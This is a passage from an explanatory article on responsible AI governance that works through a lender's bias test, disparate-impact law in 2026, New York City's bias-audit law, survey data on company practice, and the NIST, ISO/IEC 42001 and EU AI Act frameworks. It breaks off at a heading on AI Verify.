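# Responsible AI beyond fairness testing: how organisations govern robustness, transparency and their own values

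## What responsible AI means and what a bias test measures

Responsible AI is the set of policies, tests and controls by which an organisation tries to make the AI systems it builds or buys work as intended without unacceptable harm. Such systems might read scans for a hospital, rank CVs for an employer or score loan applicants for a bank. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines the term similarly and divides it into fourteen dimensions, one of which is fairness between groups of people. The others include validity (whether a system does the job its owner uses it for), robustness (how well it maintains its performance when inputs, conditions or users differ from those expected), transparency (whether the people concerned can learn that a system is in use, how its makers built and tested it,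 and why it gave a result), privacy, security and accountability.

Many people think responsible AI means only fairness, which they picture as checking whether software treats men and women, or black and white applicants, differently. This check is usually called fairness testing or bias testing. It is worth doing and has the practical advantage of producing a number, but it is easy to read too much into that number.

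### The lists of principles

Most of the vocabulary comes from published lists of principles. After 2016 governments, companies, professional bodies and charities began to put out statements of what AI systems ought to be like, and before long there were so many that researchers started reviewing them in bulk. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compare ten of these reviews. One from 2018 drew on six documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 in 2019, and Corrêa and colleagues had 200 by 2023. (The reviewers searched in different ways, so this is not a clean growth curve.)

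The lists agree with each other more than one might expect. Of the ten reviews, nine identify fairness or justice as a main principle, eight identify transparency, eight privacy, and seven accountability. Seven also include safety or "non-maleficence", the philosophers' term for not doing harm. The main principles almost never include whether the system works. Reliability appears in one review, combined with safety and security, and accuracy and validity appear in none. The guidelines that a European Union expert group published in 2019 cover this somewhat better, because their seven requirements include "technical robustness and safety".

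Agreement at this level is easy, though. Two of the reviews, both from 2022, criticise the guidelines for giving too little attention to how anyone would apply a principle to actual software. An engineer told to "be fair" still has to work out what that requires in practice.

### From a property to evidence

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loan applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and uses an AI system to approve or refuse them. The lender wants the system to be fair.

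Fairness here is a property, a quality that the lender requires the system to have. The lender cannot observe it directly, so it picks a measure, a procedure that gives a number or a grade for some aspect of the property. The measure might compare the share of women who get a loan with the share of men who do. The lender then sets a threshold, the value at which it will change the system, hold it back or withdraw it. A threshold has no effect unless somebody has to act on it, so the lender adds a control, such as a rule that no new version goes live until a named manager has checked the number and signed. The process should leave evidence, such as the dated calculation, the data behind it and the signature, so that someone outside the team can later see what happened.

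The same chain works for any property on the lists, and any step in it can fail. A lender could compute and file its ratio every month, but if it never set a threshold, no value of the ratio would stop a release.

That break seems to be common. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on AI ethics and tried to place each one in a similar chain, borrowed from safety engineering. In their version, a measure tracks an attribute of the system, and a criterion (their word for the threshold) marks the safe range. Anything outside that range is a hazard, which may or may not lead to harm. For example, a lopsided distribution of loan approvals is a hazard that can lead to the harm of a person going without a loan. Many of the measures came with no guidance on where a meaningful threshold would lie, and many had little connection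 to where people experience the harm. Rismani and colleagues also repeat an older criticism from measurement theory, that a measure can fail to capture the quality it stands for, as the bias test below illustrates.

### One bias test, worked through

The lender's system produces these results:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Women | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |

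The most common summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. For women it is 42.5 / 50 = 0.85. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so the lender passes. The ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the system approved fewer than 160 women, compared with the 200 it would have approved at the men's rate.

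The system passes the test, but the gap between the groups is probably real. If both groups had the same chance of approval, equal to the overall rate of 47%, the approval rates of groups this size would still typically differ by about 3.2 percentage points (the standard error of the difference). The actual difference is 7.5 points, or 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 2 times in 100. With a tenth as many applicants and the same two rates, the ratio would still be 0.85, but chance would produce such a gap nearly half the time. The ratio should therefore always be reported with the counts.

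### What the four-fifths rule establishes in law

The 0.80 line comes from guidelines on how employers select staff, which four US agencies issued jointly in August 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the law against discrimination at work. The official notice is the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978).

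Under the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above it that way. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's own actions discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. An employer with the lender's figures therefore could not rely on its 0.85 ratio alone. The gap is statistically significant, so the argument would be over whether 30 fewer approvals matter in practice.

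A ratio below the line does not settle the matter either, because an employer can keep a procedure that has adverse impact if it can show validity, meaning evidence that the procedure predicts or represents performance in the job. The employer should also look for an equally valid alternative that does less to exclude people. The legal basis is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court accepted claims against practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) draws on her time as chair of the EEOC and reduces the legal test for any screening device to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had earlier set out how the same law may apply to AI selection tools.

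Credit falls under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and a lender that uses the 0.80 line borrows it from employment. For decades the regulation under that Act included an "effects test", a version of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) holds that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule still forbids a lender to use a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate stand-in for sex or race.

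The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and written arguments in the first court challenge run until January 2027. A second suit followed in October. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. Other laws may apply to the same loan. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but the industry has asked a federal court to strike it down, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The hiring guidelines may also be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal, now with the White House, to rescind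 "decades-old guidelines", presumably those of 1978.

As of December 2026, the lender's ratio of 0.85 establishes very little under the federal credit statute. A worse ratio would not by itself violate the revised regulation, and the lender could not defend itself against a charge of deliberate discrimination by improving the ratio. There are still good reasons to measure it, but the lender has to decide for itself how to use the result.

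### A coin toss passes

If the lender replaced the system with a fair coin toss for each applicant, it would approve about 300 men and about 200 women. The ratio of their approval rates would be close to 1, a much better result on this test than the AI system's. The ratio would vary slightly by chance, but it would fall below 0.80 less than once in a thousand runs.

The coin is useless for deciding who gets credit. If about one applicant in four would fail to repay, then about one in four of the coin's loans will go bad. The coin also turns away half of the people who would have repaid. The ratio reflects none of this because it is calculated from two approval rates and does not include repayment. The hiring guidelines also leave this gap, by design. Where the overall selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies do not usually expect an employer to prove validity, even if the employer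 hired by coin toss.

The ratio can also improve without anybody being better off. The lender could reach 1.0 by refusing 45 more men, which brings their rate down to 42.5%, while every woman's result stays the same. An average over all women can also hide large differences among them. Say 300 of the 400 women are under fifty and the system approves 150 of them, the same 50% rate as for men. If it approves only 20 of the 100 older women, the total is still 170 and the overall ratio is still 0.85, but the ratio for older women compared with men is 0.40.

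### Other fairness measures, and why they disagree

Some fairness measures take repayment into account. A system has equal error rates if, among people who would have repaid, it refuses the same share of each group, and among people who would not have repaid, it approves the same share of each group. Its scores are calibrated if applicants with the same score repay at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

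A system generally cannot have both calibration and equal error rates, though both sound like things a fair system should have. In a hypothetical lending system, 90% of the applicants it approves would repay, as would 60% of those it refuses, with the same figures for men and for women. The system is calibrated because an approval indicates the same chance of repayment for both sexes. But its error rates differ. Among men, 270 of the approved and 180 of the refused would repay, so the system turns away 180 of 450 good borrowers, or 40%. Among women, the figures are 153 and 138, so it turns away 138 of 291, or 47%.

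To bring the women's figure down to 40%, the lender would have to approve about 36 more women from the refused pile. Only 60% of those would repay, so the repayment rate among approved women would fall from 90% to about 85%. An approval would no longer indicate the same chance of repayment for women as for men, and the approval rate for women would be slightly above the rate for men. Unless the groups repay at exactly the same rate or the system predicts perfectly, calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold, and someone has to choose between them.

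Deciding loans by coin toss would also pass a second fairness measure, equal error rates, because it would refuse half of the creditworthy men and half of the creditworthy women.

After its bias test the lender has two approval rates and the ratio between them. Here is what it still does not know about its system:

- Whether the people it approves pay the money back, and whether the system picks them out any better than a simpler method would. For scoring systems that use age as a predictive factor, the CFPB rule still requires periodic checks of predictive performance, for instance by comparing missed payments across score bands.
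- How many of the 530 people it refused would have repaid. They never got a loan, so the lender has no repayment record for them, and the error rates above rest on numbers it would have to estimate.
- Why the gap between men and women exists, and whether there are larger gaps by age, race or some combination that the test did not cover.
- What happens to the decisions when the economy turns, or a different sort of applicant arrives, or someone fills in the form wrongly.
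- Whether it can give a refused applicant the true reason for the refusal.
- Whether the loans it is making fit what it tells the public it stands for.
- Who would notice if the ratio fell to 0.70 next spring, and whether that person could stop the system.

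## Finding out whether a programme has narrowed to bias testing

A lender that tested only for bias would leave all of those questions unanswered. Critics have complained since at least 2018 that responsible AI tends to stop at bias testing. Some evidence supports them, but most of the evidence on what companies do suggests the opposite.

### What researchers build measures for

Rismani and colleagues classed 367 of the 791 measures they collected, or 46.4%, as measures of fairness, which is the best figure in the critics' favour. Transparency came next with 167, then privacy with 112 and trust with 84. Seven other principles, including responsibility, dignity and sustainability, made up about 10% in total.

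The team searched two large libraries of computing papers with 22 queries, followed up citations and asked three experts to identify missing papers. A paper qualified if it had passed peer review and proposed a way to measure how well an AI system meets one of eleven ethical principles. The team then counted each measure separately, so a paper with six formulas counts six times. This may overrepresent fairness, because fairness researchers often define several competing formulas in one paper.

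The main search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, so it misses most of the work on chatbots and nearly all of the work on AI agents. A more serious limit is that the list of principles, which came from the 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, includes neither robustness nor accuracy. Computing researchers have published a great many tests for both, but such a test could enter the collection only if its inventors had presented it as a measure of a listed principle, such as non-maleficence. The 46.4% is therefore fairness's share of the measures that researchers classify under ethics, and its share of all the tests an organisation could run on an AI system must be much smaller.

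A newer count gives fairness a smaller lead, or none. Stanford HAI searched the papers that six leading AI conferences accepted in 2025 and found 641 on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance. (One paper can count under more than one topic.)

Ready-made tools show a similar spread. The OECD keeps a public catalogue of software, checklists and training courses for trustworthy AI. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) covers the 938 tools listed on 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The team used the OECD's labels without checking them, and being listed doesn't show that anybody uses a tool. Still, an organisation looking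 for help with robustness has many tools to choose from.

### What companies report doing

Research papers are a poor guide to what goes on inside a bank or a retailer. For that there is a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which Stanford HAI publishes. It asked which AI risks their organisations consider relevant and which they actively mitigate. These are six of the fifteen risks:

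| Risk | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Privacy | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Explainability | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Fairness ranked ninth of the fifteen in 2025, and work on it fell by seven percentage points in a year when work on inaccuracy rose by sixteen. If these answers are right, at most 22% of the organisations could have a programme that deals only with fairness. The true share is probably far lower, since an organisation that works on fairness is likely to work on errors too.

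The survey leaves out China and relies on respondents' descriptions of their own employers. "Actively mitigate" could mean anything from a full testing programme to a one-line warning that a chatbot makes mistakes, and some firms may count their bias tests under regulatory compliance. But these weaknesses would have to be very large, and skew the results mostly in one direction, for companies to be preoccupied with bias despite the 22% and 71% figures.

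### What practitioners put first

Executives may not know what their engineers spend time on. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed the people who build AI in companies. Only four compare how practitioners rank different principles. Privacy came first across these four, which the reviewers attribute to privacy law.

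The four studies disagree about fairness. The two from 2022 and 2023 found it among the higher priorities, while the two from 2024 and 2025 found that practitioners ranked fairness and transparency below reliability, safety and accountability. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to who took part and where they worked, which is probably right. The lower rankings are also more recent, which fits the fall in the McKinsey figures, but four studies are too few to establish a trend.

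Smaller studies disagree in the same way. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners which of four principles they had come across in their projects. Twenty said privacy, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness. The researchers add that some people may have had a fairness problem without recognising it. De Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, interviewed 25 staff at a large South American software company and heard a lot about fairness but nothing about privacy or security. Their questions were about finding bias and preventing discrimination, so this is roughly what one would expect. A manager who sends round a questionnaire on "AI bias" to find out what the company's programme covers will get the same misleading result.

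So the claim that responsible AI programmes generally narrow to bias testing is wrong, or at least out of date. Fairness is prominent in the academic literature on measuring ethics, but has a fairly modest place in companies. Some programmes do narrow, though, for recognisable reasons.

### Why some programmes narrow

One reason is that many of the best-known AI scandals of the 2010s involved discrimination. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, cite two of the standard examples: a recruitment tool at Amazon that discriminated against women, and COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, which ProPublica found to overestimate the risk posed by black defendants. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers who tested for fairness usually did so after a public incident, or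 because one colleague kept pushing for it. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. A programme that begins in response to a public incident is likely to be designed around that incident.

Discrimination law also encourages organisations to focus on bias testing. It makes them liable for bias and, in American employment law, provides a familiar numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule. A compliance officer can look up that rule but has no equivalent reference for how accurate a CV-screening tool must be. The law does not guarantee good tests, though. In studies of regulated fields such as finance and human resources, Deng and colleagues found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it.

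Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are free software toolkits that calculate fairness metrics from a model's predictions and a label for each person's group. They have made testing much easier, but some people use them badly. The review by Deng and colleagues describes practitioners who ran every available metric without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Others deleted the column recording a person's sex, which often achieves little because other columns carry much of the same information. Existing toolkits also concentrate on a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier decisions, such as how to label the data or whether the system is predicting the right thing.

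In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster objects more broadly to relying on toolkits, arguing that they treat responsible AI as a technical problem with a known solution. Much of what stops people acting responsibly lies in the organisation, where a software library can't fix it. For instance, the culture may get in the way, or the person who notices a problem may have no power to act on it.

The impact ratio is also quick to calculate, which may matter more than anything else. The lender needs only each applicant's sex and the system's decision, and it could have both the same day. Checking whether its approvals were sound means waiting a year or two to see who stops paying, and checking whether its refusal letters make sense means asking some of the people it refused. People with short deadlines will do the quicker test, and practitioners in several of the reviewed studies said that such deadlines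 had kept their evaluations superficial.

Finally, a programme's focus depends on who runs it. A data science team will tend to look for a metric, and a legal team for an obligation. In the McKinsey survey, the most common primary owner of AI governance was information security, at 21% of organisations, followed by risk and compliance at 19%. Data and analytics was the primary owner at 13%. This may help explain why so many firms work on cybersecurity, and it means a programme can narrow to something other than bias. Designers, user researchers and policy staff are the most likely to raise properties that have no formula, and Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI teams are short of all three.

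### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's law on hiring and promotion software takes the narrow approach of testing for bias. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force from July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion and replaces or substantially assists human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

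*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an audit under Local Law 144 must contain. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor reports what share of each group it selected, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. Either way, the auditor also reports each group's impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking another law.

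The median rule for scoring tools is a strange choice, because employers seldom interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose the lender is hiring, and a tool scores 600 male and 400 female applicants. If 300 of the men and 200 of the women score above the median, both groups have a rate of 50% and the published ratio is 1.0. But if the lender interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of those are men, it interviews 13.3% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.38. Filippi and colleagues (2023) make the more general point in *Local Law 144* that the metric cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. They found that it could fail on real recruitment data as well as in theory.

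The audit also has gaps unrelated to the median. It does not test whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job, so a tool that scored applicants at random would get an excellent report, just as the coin toss did for loans. The required statistics do not cover age or disability. They also do not show whether the tool would give the same person the same score if the CV arrived in a different format, or whether a rejected candidate could find out why.

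Even within its narrow subject, the law leaves much open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it, or what evidence the auditor must collect. Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for this law that adds a governance review and a risk assessment to the required statistics.

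Few employers have published even the minimum. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of those employers had New York jobs open at the time, but the proportions are similar for that group, with 14 audits and 12 notices according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

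The missing audits cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance": a missing audit might mean a violation, a tool outside the law's scope, or no tool at all.

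An employer with a bad impact ratio may also be safer publishing nothing, because the highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues report that the audits in the student study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. The published audits cannot show whether the tools are really that even-handed or whether employers with worse tools withheld their results or decided that the law did not apply to them.

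Gerchick and colleagues then collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. One of the main faults was missing data, because many applicants do not state their sex or race and the calculation leaves them out.

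The lender's figures show how much missing data can matter. Its 1,000 loan applicants gave a ratio of 0.85. Suppose another 100 people had left the question about sex blank, and the system had approved 40 of them. If those 40 were all men and the 60 it refused were all women, men's approval rate would be 340 out of 640 and women's 170 out of 460, and the ratio would drop to 0.70. If the 40 were all women and the 60 all men, women would have a slightly higher approval rate than men. Both extremes are unlikely, but the missing answers make the ratio of 0.85 less precise than it looks. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in the New York audits, they found that the tools could often be below the four-fifths line.

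The city has enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing.

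### The critics and the reply to them

In a well-known 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum criticised the focus on bias. They argue that people who set out to fix a biased system have already accepted that it should exist. Engineers who make face recognition work equally well on everyone also make it better at surveilling the people it used to misidentify, and nobody has asked whether to build it or who should control the data. A lender has the same problem if it approves different groups at equal rates for a loan that ruins a third of its borrowers.

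Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses made a similar argument to European lawmakers in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights. They argue that debiasing treats discrimination as merely a fault in datasets and models, which leaves technology companies to define and fix it. They say this approach also overlooks harms that come from how these companies produce AI and from other institutions' growing dependence on them.

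Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that a lot of AI does not work. Debates about ethics tend to assume that a product does what its seller says and then ask whether it does so fairly. Raji and colleagues describe systems for tasks that no software could perform, systems with plain engineering errors, systems that broke down in real conditions, and systems that their makers had oversold. All of these can hurt people without treating any group worse than another. They conclude that regulators should make sellers show that a product works before the discussion moves on to its values.

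The usual reply, which has good support, is that organisations are in no danger of testing too much for bias, because most still do it badly or not at all. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries and found that fairness often lost out to model performance, deadlines and missing features. In a review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that even people assigned to responsible AI work lack the training for it. Matters have improved since about 2023, and some companies now have established procedures for testing fairness. But if only 22% of organisations are doing anything about fairness, a campaign against bias testing would mostly give the rest an excuse to keep doing nothing.

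This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks companies spend too much effort on bias, but it does not address the argument about functionality. New York could enforce its law perfectly, with complete data and a better metric, and still not know whether the tools pick good employees. Powles and Nissenbaum's argument also still holds as a point about what a bias test cannot decide, but it does not describe the average company in 2025 well, because managers seem to worry much more about wrong answers and hackers than about bias.

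### A check for empty rows

None of these averages can tell an organisation about its own programme, but a table can, and it does not take long to make. Write down each property the programme is supposed to cover. Next to it put the latest test somebody actually ran, the threshold for acting on the result, and the name of the person who has to act. Fill it in from dated records and leave the policy document out of it, since a policy will usually mention everything. The lender's table might look like this:

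| Property | Latest test | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Impact ratio by sex, last month | 0.80 | Credit risk manager |
| Validity | Missed payments by score band, last year | None | Credit risk manager |
| Robustness | None | None | None |
| Transparency | None | None | Complaints team |
| Privacy | Review of who opened applicants' files, last quarter | Any unexplained access | Data protection officer |
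| Organisational values | None | None | None |

This lender does more than test for bias, but nobody has looked at robustness or the company's own stated values. Someone checks missed payments every year, but without a threshold. The complaints team is responsible for transparency but has no information to work with.

A row can be legitimately empty. Software that sorts photographs of machine parts, for example, probably needs no fairness test, provided that somebody has written down why and signed it. A full row can be misleading, particularly when the same test appears in several places. If the lender lists the impact ratio under fairness, accountability and organisational values, it should count it as one test.

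## Choosing a governance framework and the properties to cover

An organisation could write its own list of properties for a table like the lender's, but many borrow from a governance framework, a document that names required properties and the organisational steps for achieving and checking them. In the survey that Stanford HAI publishes, business leaders also named the rules that influenced their responsible AI work in 2025. Sixty percent named the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, had 36%, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST had 33%. Twelve percent reported no influence. A framework can influence an organisation that does not follow it, so these figures are an upper limit on how many organisations follow each one.

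The table compares those two AI frameworks with the EU's AI Act and Singapore's AI Verify.

| Framework | Properties named | Binding? | Numerical thresholds? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias | No | None | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it |
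| ISO/IEC 42001 | No fixed list; mentions security, safety, fairness, transparency and data quality | No, unless a contract requires it | None | Internal auditors, plus an outside certifier if the organisation wants a certificate |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Risk management, data quality (including bias), documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | The provider itself for most listed uses, an independent body for some products and biometric systems, then public authorities |
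| AI Verify | Eleven principles, including fairness, explainability, robustness, safety, security and human oversight | No | None | The organisation itself, or a tester it hires |

None of the four sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet, so an organisation that adopted them all would still have to decide how accurate a loan system must be.

### The NIST framework

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. The chapter on properties, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists the seven characteristics in the table. "Valid and reliable", which includes robustness, is the base for the others, since a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy even if it is private and well explained. Accountability and transparency relate to all the rest, because it is hard to tell from outside whether an opaque system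 is safe or fair. NIST warns that a system can make balanced predictions across groups and still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities cannot use it.

This list covers more than most of the lists of principles, which rarely mention whether a system works. It is also short and free, so its items make good rows for a table.

The rest of the framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the lender, governing means deciding who owns the loan system, who can stop it and what the company's policy is. Mapping means writing down what the system is for, who uses it and whom it affects. Measuring means testing the system against the properties the lender has chosen, and managing means deciding which problems to fix first and whether to keep using the system. Governing is part of the other three functions, and most users would start with it and then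 move on to mapping.

The functions break down into categories and subcategories, and an organisation may use all of them or only some. The actions "do not constitute a checklist", according to the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgement. This flexibility lets a hospital and a shoe shop use the same document. But an outsider learns very little from the claim "we follow NIST", because a lender could make it after a year of testing or after a workshop.

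NIST is revising the framework, but its website gives no details of the changes. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage most at risk is probably a category under "govern" that prioritises diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risk. The plan did not ask NIST to drop fairness between groups, though NIST may reword that part too. An organisation that relies on version 1.0 should keep a dated copy and record which version it used, because its policy may otherwise cite passages that no longer exist.

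### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation runs an activity and improves it. Companies already use the same design for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The requirements in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), to give the standard its formal title, take up clauses 4 to 10:

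- Clause 4, context: the organisation works out what its AI systems are for, what role it has in each, whose expectations matter and which activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets its risk criteria, assesses risks and effects on people, picks controls and sets objectives.
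- Clause 7, support: it provides money, skilled staff and records.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plans and assessments.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, audits itself and reports to management.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and their causes.

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine headings, including data, suppliers, the system's life cycle and information for users. An organisation can leave controls out or add its own, but it must explain its choices in a statement of applicability. In *ISO 42001*, an article for the audit firm Schellman, Gierl (2026) reports that most of the controls apply to most organisations and that auditors usually start from this statement.

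Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation also decides for itself which risks are acceptable. One lender might tolerate wrongly refusing a tenth of its good borrowers and another half, and both could conform to the standard if they had assessed the risk, written down the criterion and kept to it. A certificate is therefore much stronger evidence about how an organisation runs its AI work than about any particular system.

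### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law that bans some uses of AI, closely regulates "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the lender's system would be high-risk if it had customers in the EU.

Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use (Article 9), use suitable data and examine it for bias (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). It must also give deployers usable instructions (Article 13), design the system so that people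 can oversee it (Article 14), and make it accurate, robust and secure (Article 15). Deployers have fewer duties, including following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring its performance.

None of the seven articles is devoted to fairness. It comes in mainly through Article 10, which requires providers to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider that only calculated an impact ratio would leave most of the seven articles unmet.

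Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure for what is appropriate. Providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Attempts to turn the article into a checklist also lack a threshold. For example, *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check of whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record, so a system with a very high error rate would pass that check if the rate was documented.

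The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

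A system on the market or in use before its compliance date is exempt from the new rules until someone significantly changes its design. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. It will probably also lead to arguments about whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

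The late standards matter because authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the corresponding part of the Act. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

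The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It deals mainly with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its reach in saying that it "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month. Providers therefore have a recognised way to show that their quality management is sound, but none yet to show that a system is accurate or robust enough.

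ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so conforming to it does not bring the same presumption of conformity as EN 18286. The two are easy to confuse, particularly since CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026.

### AI Verify

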